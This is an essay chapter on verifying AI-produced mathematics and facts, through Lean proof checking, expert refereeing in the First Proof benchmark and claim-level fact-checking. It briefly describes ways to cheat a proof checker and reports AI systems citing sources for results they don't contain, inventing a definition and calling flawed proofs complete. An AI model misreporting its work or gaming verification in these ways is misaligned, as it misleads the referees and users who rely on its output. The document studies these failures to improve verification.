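If one AI model claims that a mathematical conjecture is true and another claims it is false, a computer can settle the dispute without anyone reading either argument. Somebody first has to write the conjecture in a formal language, and one of the models has to supply a complete proof in that language. Checking the proof then takes little effort and is very reliable. Most of the effort goes into writing the formal conjecture and proof, and a mistake in translating the conjecture can make the result worthless.

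### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Much of the recent work with AI uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user defines objects, states a theorem about them and writes a proof, usually with the help of Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so the kernel can check the work of an unreliable AI model as safely as that of a famous mathematician.

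Suppose one model submits a proof of a statement and another submits a proof of its negation. If Lean's kernel accepted both, anyone could combine them to prove any statement, including 0 = 1. So at most one of the two proofs can pass, provided that Lean's rules and axioms are consistent and that both models worked on exactly the same statement. Mathematicians generally trust that the rules and axioms are consistent, although a system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. In practice, nearly all the trouble comes from ensuring that the statement is the same.

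The dispute may also stay open because neither model finds a proof. The conjecture could even be independent of the axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

Once a proof is in Lean, checking it costs so little that, by the break-even rule, every proof is worth checking, not just the disputed ones. The main cost is getting the question and the proof into Lean.

### Sixty-eight conjectures to prove or refute

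The cleanest case is a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI models each conjecture as a Lean statement and asked them to prove either the statement or its negation. Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the 68 from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty.

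One of them, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both qualify, and the second has a slightly smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small for suitable large *n*. Two models asked for a quick opinion a year earlier might well have both repeated Erdős's guess, in which case disagreement routing would have accepted it.

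Other benchmarks of open problems require an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a particular graph. Adamczewski and Bloom give several reasons for preferring formal proofs. Most open problems need a general argument rather than a single object. Passing a numerical test is often only evidence that an answer is right. Each problem also needs its own testing program, and these programs can have errors. For example, another Epoch benchmark dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Finally, a test can confirm an object that exists, but if no such object exists, the task has no solution. In Lean, a model can instead prove that no such object exists.

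A submitter could still try to cheat by proving a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the result as an axiom. Comparator, the checking program that Adamczewski and Bloom used, compares the submitted statement and every definition it relies on with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof in the kernel from scratch. The verdict then depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which Comparator runs.

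Finding the proofs was expensive. In the main test, five models had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, at roughly $10,000 per resolution, and the other models resolved none. Counting further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved five in all, for more than $220,000 of computing. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. A failed attempt is weak evidence about the conjecture, or even about the model's mathematics, because a model can have a correct argument and be unable to write it in Lean, especially when the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks.

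Someone also had to make sure that the problems were stated correctly. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library of formalized conjectures. An AI system translated the other 18 from ordinary mathematical prose, a process called autoformalization, and Bloom reviewed each translation. Every model then used the same statements in every attempt.

### When *n* − 1 is not less than *n*

Most readers accept that *n* − 1 is less than *n* because they think of the integers, but the claim can become false when translated into Lean. If *n* counts something, such as the points in a diagram, a translator may reasonably declare it a natural number, and Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so the result is 0 whenever it would otherwise be negative. This means 0 − 1 = 0, so the claim fails when *n* is 0.

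| Formal version | What it claims at *n* = 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| For every integer *n*, *n* − 1 < *n* | −1 < 0 | provable |
| For every natural number *n*, *n* − 1 < *n* | 0 < 0 | refutable |
| For every natural number *n* of at least 1, *n* − 1 < *n* | nothing | provable |

One model could prove the version for integers while another refuted the version for all natural numbers, and Lean would accept both proofs. The proofs don't contradict each other, because they concern different statements. Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person must still confirm that the statement matches what the questioner meant, just as somebody had to say what "second largest" meant for [5, 5, 3].

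The fault is easy to spot in a single line but much harder in a research problem that depends on pages of definitions. Erdős's problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may never settle as one counts higher, so mathematicians use several definitions. Exact density requires the share to settle, while upper and lower density are the highest and lowest levels that the share keeps approaching. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent in an earlier project disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remained open. Two models that disagree about that part of the problem could therefore both be right, if one used exact density and the other used upper density.

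### What the $5 covers

Published costs for this kind of work range from $5 for a problem to $100,000 for a book, but they cover very different things.

The $5 is the average cost for 32 problems solved by Theo, a system of cooperating AI agents. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) drew the problems at random from PutnamBench, a collection of 672 undergraduate competition problems. These are already written in Lean, so nobody had to translate the questions, and Theo found the proofs and wrote them in Lean. The $5 is based on subscription pricing. The work used about $150 of a $200 subscription, and would have cost $939 at the metered price, or about $29 per problem.

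Research papers cost far more to formalize. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also used Theo to formalize the main theorems of seven papers, this time including the statements. This would have cost $13,681 at metered prices, with papers ranging from $438 to $4,527, but the team paid about $1,200 for six months of subscriptions. These figures leave out the time of the human experts who confirmed that each formal statement matched its paper. Theo also skipped the algorithms in some of the papers, and formalizing them would have added work.

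Theo usually proves a paper's own results and uses cited results from earlier work as axioms. Two of the seven papers needed no extra axioms, and four needed two or three each. In the remaining paper, Theo found a counterexample to a lemma that the published proof relied on. It then added an axiom stating the bound that the lemma was supposed to establish, and proved the rest. The paper's theorems may well be true, but the published proof doesn't work as written.

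If a proof uses earlier results as extra axioms, Lean's verdict depends on those axioms being correct. If a translator misstates an earlier result badly enough to make it false, the new axiom may contradict the rest of the library, and Lean could then accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. Someone therefore has to compare each borrowed result with its source. This takes much less work than proving the result again, and journal referees don't normally recheck cited theorems either.

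The $100,000 figure comes from a much larger job. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 AI agents translated a graduate combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages in one week. The work cost about $200 per page, or $300 for each of the 340 main definitions and theorems. The total is an estimate, because the team's logs didn't record how much of the agents' input qualified for a discount on repeated text. Without any discount, it would have been $430,000. About half of the input went to agents that the team never resumed after restarting the system, so a second book should be cheaper. The team thinks the cost could fall by a factor of three to ten without better models.

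They checked only some of the key statements by hand. The definition of one operation, which the textbook takes five pages to describe, shows why this matters. Different agents wrote two versions for different parts of the project, and both were wrong. One ignored a condition and the other reversed a direction. Other agents then proved lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong versions. When a lemma was false, they left counterexamples but didn't trace the problem to the definition.

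A correct proof is therefore weak evidence that the definitions behind it are right, but a familiar fact that can't be proved is a good warning that they are wrong. For this reason, Theo tries to prove several well-known facts about a newly defined object before relying on the definition, much as a programmer runs small tests on a new function.

### How often an accepted proof proves the wrong thing

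Lean can certify that a theorem is well formed and that its proof is complete, but somebody has to compare the theorem with the original prose to check that they say the same thing. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both checks on 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced a file that Lean accepted for 92.2% of them, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. Unfinished proofs explain almost none of the gap. When the agent was assisted by AIProver, a specialist system for Lean, the figures rose to 100% and 79.8%.

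These rates count a theorem as a success if any one of four attempts worked, so a user would still have to decide which attempt to trust. An attempt with both systems cost $1.55, or $6.20 for four. Two AI models each made two comparisons to judge a translation, which had to pass all four. This strict test probably rejected some good translations. Even so, a system that produces an accepted file every time but the right theorem four times out of five is risky to use unless someone reads its output.

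*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower error rate than Jana and colleagues' test. The system translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization, and Lean accepted all 20 projects without gaps. Experts then compared 494 items with the papers and judged 473 faithful. The other 21 had also passed Lean. The lower error rate isn't surprising, because Bai and colleagues had prepared a library of background results for this field, and an AI checker compared each statement with its source before the proof stage. Thirteen papers had no errors, while one had six among its 24 items.

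In one of the 21, the original paper claimed that a system's path converges in a strong sense if a certain property holds. The Lean version didn't mention the path. It assumed the property and then concluded that the property holds, so its proof was a single word, the name of the function that returns its input unchanged. An AI checker had approved the translation, perhaps because the paper said only that the result followed "by a similar argument".

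Taken at face value, 21 errors in 494 would mean that anyone who trusted the Lean output without reading it would get the wrong verdict about 4% of the time. Almost none of that error comes from the proof checker. Removing the errors required two experts to examine every paper, which took about 988 comparisons, or 47 for each error found.

Disagreement routing could help at the translation stage. Two models would translate the same question separately, and a program would try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. Jana and colleagues use a similar test in training to compare a new translation with one known to be good. A person would review only the pairs that weren't proved equivalent. Some of that review would be unnecessary, because a proof attempt can fail even when the versions are equivalent. The more serious problem is that both models might make the same mistake. For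 example, both might wrongly declare *n* a natural number, and their translations would then be equivalent but wrong.

### What only the author can settle

Sometimes a careful expert can't tell which translation is right either, because the original has more than one sensible reading. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that stops and asks the original paper's author in such cases. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about the effect of a treatment during extreme events, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The system gave a case where the main formula yields 3/2 but the true effect is 3/4. The authors accepted a repair that kept the formula and added the conditions the proof had been using.

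The same run made 94 interpretations explicit, most of which an AI agent could infer from context. Only the authors could answer four further questions, including whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. They also had to choose between repairs, because there are usually many ways to fix a false theorem and the smallest change may sacrifice the part they care about most. The sample was three papers by the system's own developers, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur. In another of the three, on optimal transport, all twelve results held as printed.

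If two models disagreed about this paper's formula, they could have been evaluating a claim its authors never meant to make. A few minutes of an author's time would then be more useful than days of formal proof. With old problems, nobody can ask the author. When an Erdős problem had several possible meanings, Bloom chose the version he thought best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

### Seven hundred manuscripts, some of them with proofs in Lean

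On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing on average at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

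For those 42%, a skeptic can run the proof through a checker and then read the statement, the definitions behind it and any added axioms. For the rest, somebody has to follow the argument. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the day after the release OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. A proof checker would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign. Some of the revisions concerned citations, which proof checkers don't verify.

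Reading a manuscript may not even be possible. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the one on a problem that had interested him for years. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. A Lean proof can be just as unreadable and still settle whether the theorem is true.

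OpenAI's figures for its best-known claim suggest that formalizing a proof no longer has to take longer than finding it. Mint reports that the model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Both figures come from OpenAI, which had good reason to devote a lot of resources to this result.

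Complete Lean proofs don't settle every dispute about a result. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, all with complete Lean proofs. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If two models disagree about whether a theorem is new, or whose idea it was, people have to read the literature.

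### When the definitions are already in the library

Settling a field's first dispute formally can be very expensive, because someone has to formalize the background mathematics before anyone can state the question. Gloeckle and colleagues want the cost of formalizing a paper to depend on its length rather than on how much earlier mathematics is missing from the library. They estimate that this would require formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks, enough to state the vast majority of modern theorems. At $100,000 each, the textbooks would cost $100 million to $1 billion, though cheaper methods should reduce that.

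The cost is more manageable for a single field. If formalizing a textbook cost $100,000 and supplied the definitions for 1,000 later disputes, it would add $100 to the cost of settling each one. If only one dispute needed those definitions, it would add the full $100,000, which few disagreements between AI models could justify. Formalization is therefore most attractive in fields where many questions use the same objects.

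Reuse can also begin on a small scale. Bai and colleagues translated part of a standard book on their subject, then used the result for all 20 papers. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues propose linking papers, so that a theorem proved in one replaces an axiom in another. *PaperFormalizer* lets each author build a personal collection of proved results. In its case study, the collection supplied about 2,500 lines of Lean, compared with about 26,000 for the paper itself, so it saved only a modest amount of work on that paper. The saving should grow if the author keeps working on similar problems.

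Once the definitions are in place, the expert may only need to read a short formal statement. The models still have to find a proof, which a good library makes easier but doesn't guarantee. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through OpenAI's October release. The other 51 were available in Lean, but nobody had yet proved or refuted them.

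## Research proofs in ordinary prose: weeks of organizing and dozens of referees

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary prose, and another mathematician has to read such a proof to find out whether it works. First Proof, a project that poses unpublished research problems to AI systems, has recorded in unusual detail what that reading takes. Its organizers didn't formally grade the first batch of answers, in February 2026. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organizers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second batch, the organizers brought in thirty referees.

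### About a hundred referee reports

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) chose ten problems that the contributors had already solved, with proofs of at most eight pages, but had not published. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to work without human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and combine the results: ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich; Momus, from Princeton; and one from UCLA. The four systems produced 39 solutions rather than 40 because errors on OpenAI's side left ProofCouncil with no answer to Problem 6.

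The problem authors suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations three experts had agreed to review each problem. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked, so there were between 78 and 117 reports. The 24 solutions whose number of referees is clear from the editors' summaries had about 2.5 each on average, so the total was probably close to 100 (an estimate, not a published count). First Proof announced the batch on 14 March and published the results on 10 June, about twelve and a half weeks later.

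Each solution received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Referees chose minor over major revisions if a mathematician who knew the field could fix the fault so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

The editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12, and First Proof counts both grades as a pass. They asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

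The referees seldom disagreed about anything important. One called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions. Those who read its solution to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The summaries describe no dispute over whether a solution should pass, whereas the readers of grant purposes gave the same answer on only 77% of texts. But the referees sat in the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. No second panel graded the same proofs, so the referees' verdict error is unknown.

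### Twelve dollars to write, a day and a half to read

The computing bills differed widely.

| System | Solutions | Passed | Computing cost per solution | Computing cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | $354 | $531 |
| UCLA harness | 10 | 5 | $480 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $12 | $23 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | $101 | $1,014 |

(Momus's figures are estimates from list prices, and its team reported technical faults that corrupted part of the run. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven" problems, presumably because of the missing answer to Problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved.)

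If all thirty referees worked through both days of the meeting, they spent a total of 60 days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each, not counting travel, the editors' work or the weeks of organizing. ChatGPT took about 39 minutes per problem. First Proof gave its referees only modest research funding. At $200 an hour for an eight-hour day, the reading would have cost about $2,500 per solution, roughly 200 times the cost of ChatGPT's computing and seven times the cost of ProofCouncil's.

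Reading was still much quicker than finding most of these proofs by hand. The contributors of Problem 5 needed four to five weeks, and those of Problem 6 made a serious effort over four or five months. But the contributors of Problem 7 proved a related fact in about an hour, spent two or three more hours trying to extend it, and then found a counterexample almost at once. The referees who read four AI solutions to Problem 7 may well have spent more time on it than its contributors did.

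### The same answer from two bad proofs

Disagreement routing compares answers, but the answer to a proof problem may carry very little information. Four of the ten problems state a result and ask for a proof, so every complete solution reaches the same conclusion, and a reader learns nothing by comparing the conclusions.

Problem 3 concerns several coins whose weights add up to 1, each landing heads with probability *p*. It asks for which values of *p* the heads weigh at least *p* in total with probability at least *p*, whatever the individual weights. This inequality fails at *p* = 0.4. With three coins of equal weight, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, which happens 35.2% of the time. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspect that the inequality may hold for every *p* up to 1/3. They proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they think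 the full range may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both tried to prove the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published work, but the cited sources don't appear to contain any of them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas and pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas is an open conjecture. Someone who compared only the two answers would have seen agreement and accepted both. The UCLA harness runs on ChatGPT's underlying model, so a shared error of this kind is unsurprising. ProofCouncil's proof, which passed, claimed less. It showed where the inequality fails and proved it for particular values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

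Two models can also reach the same answer when only one of them has a valid proof. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain randomly disturbed curve can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both concluded that it can't. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's argument essentially flawless, and its method was new. ChatGPT applied a theorem that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for all of them, and the exceptions were the hard part of the problem. The editors said a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

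On Problem 8, three systems argued for the correct answer, yes, and none of them had an acceptable proof.

Problems 1, 5, 7 and 8 are yes-or-no questions. As far as the editors' summaries show, ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT never contradicted one another on them, yet 5 of their 12 proofs failed (42%). Over all ten problems, 13 of the three systems' 29 proofs failed (45%). So agreement on the conclusion hardly lowered the risk of a bad proof, and checking only the disputed conclusions would have helped little even if it were free. Twelve proofs are too few to support a stronger claim. Comparing conclusions did expose Momus, which gave the wrong answer to Problems 1 and 8.

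Answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. Problem 9 is to find a way to obtain certain numbers by counting combinatorial objects. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT proposed three different ways, all of which passed, and the problem's contributors had a fourth.

### Steps that the proof calls standard

Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions often covered the routine parts of an argument in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was mostly clear, but at the crucial point it gave one vague paragraph, relied on standard arguments that weren't enough, and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

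Some citations credited papers with material they don't contain. For Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the theorem isn't in that paper. For Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and credited it to a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality. A reader who didn't know the literature could easily have missed either error.

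Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. All three passing solutions to Problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without properly crediting him, and two reused his labels for points in the argument. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote, "Given that these other papers are cited, it is pretty shocking that mine is ..." Schwartz had also contributed the problem. It is hard to find a referee with no connection to a subject when so few people know it well.

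Referees can reject some bad proofs quickly. On the first page of its solution to Problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities between quantities that depend on the sizes of two boxes. One referee noticed that doubling every side multiplies the left-hand sides by 16 and the right-hand sides by 32. An inequality like that must fail at some size, so the argument can't work as written.

To accept a proof, a referee has to be satisfied with every step. One of the three referees who found the UCLA solution to Problem 6 correct also called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Binary search for the first disputed step doesn't help, because two prose proofs may have no steps in common.

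Proofs that are nearly right may take the longest to settle. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that appears nowhere in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how somebody might prove it. A referee of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair it. That is longer than the average reading, and somebody might then have to review the repair.

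### A price for wrong proofs

In the second batch, a wrong proof counted no worse than no proof at all. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, and the referees still wrote 10 to 15 reports on them. None of the five came from ChatGPT. The prompt OpenAI supplied for it included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have discouraged such admissions.

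First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores in its third batch, so a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some of the ten problems unanswered.

A simple model shows how a penalty can stand in for the reader's time. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong proof scores −*w*. A system whose proof has probability *q* of being correct gains by submitting it only if *q* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). Now suppose that reading a proof costs *c* and that a correct proof is worth *V*. Reading is worthwhile only if *q* is above *c*/*V*. The two thresholds coincide when

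*w* = *c*/(*V* − *c*).

If the time spent reading a proof is worth a fifth as much as a correct proof, the right penalty is 1/4. If it is worth half as much, the penalty should be 1, and a system should withhold any proof that is more likely wrong than right. First Proof mentioned only discouraging incorrect answers, not penalizing systems for the referees' time they use. The scheme also needs systems that can estimate how likely their proofs are to be correct. An overconfident system will submit a wrong proof anyway, and ChatGPT described its solution to Problem 5 as complete and unconditional.

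Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the third batch, which had five systems and ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36, while OpenAI's previous model had got five right for $117 in June. Writing a proof had become about 70% cheaper in four months, but the meeting still took thirty people two days. Reviewers also had to read the solutions from a harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, which cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution it submitted.

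ProofCouncil, which now used Astra as its base model, got nine right for $1,888. It cost $185 more per problem than Astra alone, but produced two more correct proofs and raised the number of solutions with adequate citations from four to seven. If referees' time is worth $200 an hour, the harness would pay for itself by saving them a total of one hour per problem, which seems likely because a single wrong proof can occupy two or three people. However, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

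### Giving the reading to another model

Having an AI model read the proof would be far cheaper than using a panel of experts, but finding out how often the model is wrong first requires expert grades. *QEDBench* (2026), which studies the automatic grading of university-level proofs, had PhD-level experts mark AI solutions on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. It also compared two kinds of rubric, which one AI model wrote and another checked, to see how much the grading instructions matter. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) also reports human evaluations alongside those of three AI models, each with and without a special checking pipeline.

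A grader that does well on university exercises may still be unreliable on research proofs. Exercises usually have known solutions and use familiar methods, whereas the most troublesome errors in First Proof depended on what a specialist paper did or didn't contain.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that their harness, Ansatz, a later system from UCLA, passed on all ten second-batch problems under their own criterion. An AI verifier accepted full solutions to nine, including Problem 4, on which every system had failed in June. The tenth pass was for a partial result on Problem 3. The official UCLA entry had earned five passes from the referees. The difference between five and ten doesn't measure the verifier's error, because Ansatz is a different system and some of its searches ran for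 longer. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model's acceptance isn't expert validation, and experts have not yet read these proofs.

Their system may still help a human reader decide where to start. It records which earlier claims each new claim depends on, and withdrawing a claim also removes everything that was built on it. In one of their examples, a theorem's own argument is sound but relies on a faulty lemma, so the software marks the theorem as affected as well. An expert with two hours could begin with the lemma that supports the most later results. (The example illustrates how the software should behave, not how accurately AI models find the faulty lemma.)

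Records like these would also allow disagreement routing within a proof. Two AI verifiers could read every lemma, and a referee would read only those on which they differed. This might save a lot of time on the UCLA solution to Problem 6, where the difficulty lay in tangled technical detail. It is riskier when a hard step is labeled "standard". Both verifiers might accept the step for the same bad reason, and the referee would never see where the proof fails.

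### Papers that no human will read

First Proof limited each solution to twelve pages and recruited its referees in advance. Most AI-written mathematics has neither advantage. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom of the Erdős problems website said that people without much mathematical training were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages, with proofs that AI had found, checked and written up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. He didn't say how many such papers there were.

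Famous results attract readers more easily. When OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine leading mathematicians contributed to a companion paper about the counterexample's correctness and importance. Liam Price, who has used chatbots to solve several Erdős problems and is also on the ProofCouncil team, doesn't think he can verify the solutions himself. He relies on Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, to help find mathematicians willing to check them.

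A correct proof may turn out not to be new. At Christmas 2025, Barreto posted what he and Price believed was the first solution of an open Erdős problem by AI alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem in 1977. The site also now gets less attention from one of its best readers, Terence Tao, who was among its most active commenters but has stepped away to get his own work done.

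OpenAI's October release contained 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Lean proofs exist for 42% of them, which leaves about 216 whose arguments an expert would have to follow in prose. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, reading them would take about 330 expert days, and longer if the manuscripts run to more than twelve pages. Thirty referees meeting for two days every three months would need well over a year.

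## Factual questions: looking up the source

When two AI models disagree about when a bridge opened or who directed a film, somebody has usually written the answer down. Settling the dispute means finding and reading that record, which takes far less skill than refereeing a proof and often costs less than a cent. The cost rises when the record is hard to find, and some records are less conclusive than they appear.

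### Two scores for one game

Suppose someone asks two models about Game 6 of the 2013 NBA Finals. Both answer that Miami beat San Antonio and that LeBron James scored 32 points, but the first gives the final score as 103–100 and the second gives it as 95–88.

The first step is to split each answer into claims small enough to check one at a time. Here the three claims are the winner, the score and James's points. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes this as the usual first stage of automatic fact-checkers for long answers. Each claim has to make sense on its own. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film is meant. Splitting can also lose the connection between claims. If an answer says that a minister resigned because of a scandal, a careless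 split produces two true claims, that the minister resigned and that there was a scandal, but loses the claim that one caused the other. For *VeriFact* (2025), human annotators went through 1,168 extracted facts, adding missing context and facts that the software had overlooked.

The second step is to compare the claims. The models' answers match on the winner and on James's points, so disagreement routing sends only the score for checking.

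The third step is to retrieve a source, here the league's box score, and the fourth is to decide whether it supports either claim. The box score lists 103–100, so the first model was right. (A source can also contradict both claims, or contain nothing about them.) The reader has to check that the box score is for the right game, because Miami won Game 7 two days later by 95–88. A search for "Miami San Antonio 95–88" would find a genuine page that seems to confirm the wrong answer.

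The last step is to judge whether the source is reliable, which is easy here because the league's own scorers recorded the game as it happened.

### How many people live in Paris?

One model gives the population of Paris as about 2.1 million, and another gives about 13 million. France's national statistics office publishes figures that support both, the smaller for the city itself and the larger for the wider area from which people commute. A third model might give 2.2 million, which was right for the city about ten years ago.

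More sources won't settle this, because each gives a figure for a particular boundary and year. Somebody has to ask what the figure is for. A person planning a city election needs the first figure, and a person planning a regional railway probably needs the second. As with the second largest element of [5, 5, 3], the asker can settle the matter in seconds. A researcher who can't reach the asker can only report both figures with their definitions.

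Reputable sources sometimes conflict even after everyone has agreed on the date and the definition, though this may be fairly rare. In the annotation work for *VeriTrail* (2025), people read nine or ten articles about each claim and marked the evidence as conflicting with no clear resolution in only 1.6% of their labels. But those claims were not chosen because models disagreed about them, and unresolved conflicts are probably more common among disputed claims.

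A model used to settle a disagreement also has trouble with questions whose answers depend on the date. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained small open models on invented facts and then retrained them with a changed answer. When asked the question directly, the models gave the new answer. When asked to check a proposed answer, they often accepted both the new one and the old one. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

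### Finding an answer and confirming one

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. The answer to one question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, is a 1992 video game described mainly through other games in its series. One clue is that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the title may take dozens of searches, but anyone who already has a candidate can check the clues one by one.

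Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, counted how often three open models called a search tool to find an answer and how often they called it to check a proposed one. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA tests general assistants.

| Model | BrowseComp: find / check | BrowseComp-zh: find / check | GAIA: find / check |
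|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

A dispute involves two proposed answers, however, and refuting one doesn't establish the other. Checking both would take GLM-4.5 about 36 calls on BrowseComp, half as many as a new search. On GAIA it would take about 21, more than the 17 needed to search again. (A new search is a poor settler, though. GLM-4.5 got only 19% of BrowseComp questions right in a single attempt.)

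Checking improved the final answers. The checking model listed the conditions in the question, searched for evidence on each one and scored the answer by the share it could confirm. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 was right 35.7% of the time when it made eight attempts and took the most common answer. Increasing this to 32 attempts required about 560 more calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers instead used about 100 more calls and raised accuracy to 45%.

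Over 32 attempts, GLM-4.5 found the correct answer at least once on 67% of the questions, but the best system that Zeng and colleagues built from it gave the correct final answer on only 54%. The search settings differed somewhat, so the gap isn't an exact error rate, but it suggests that the system's checker often chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

On a fourth benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, checking hardly helped. One of its questions asks how much text OpenAI's codex-1 agent could handle at once in May 2025. The answer is 192,000 tokens, and confirming that number takes nearly the same search as finding it. The same is true of the basketball score. A proposed answer saves work only when it gives the searcher a better place to start, as the title of a video game does and a bare number usually doesn't.

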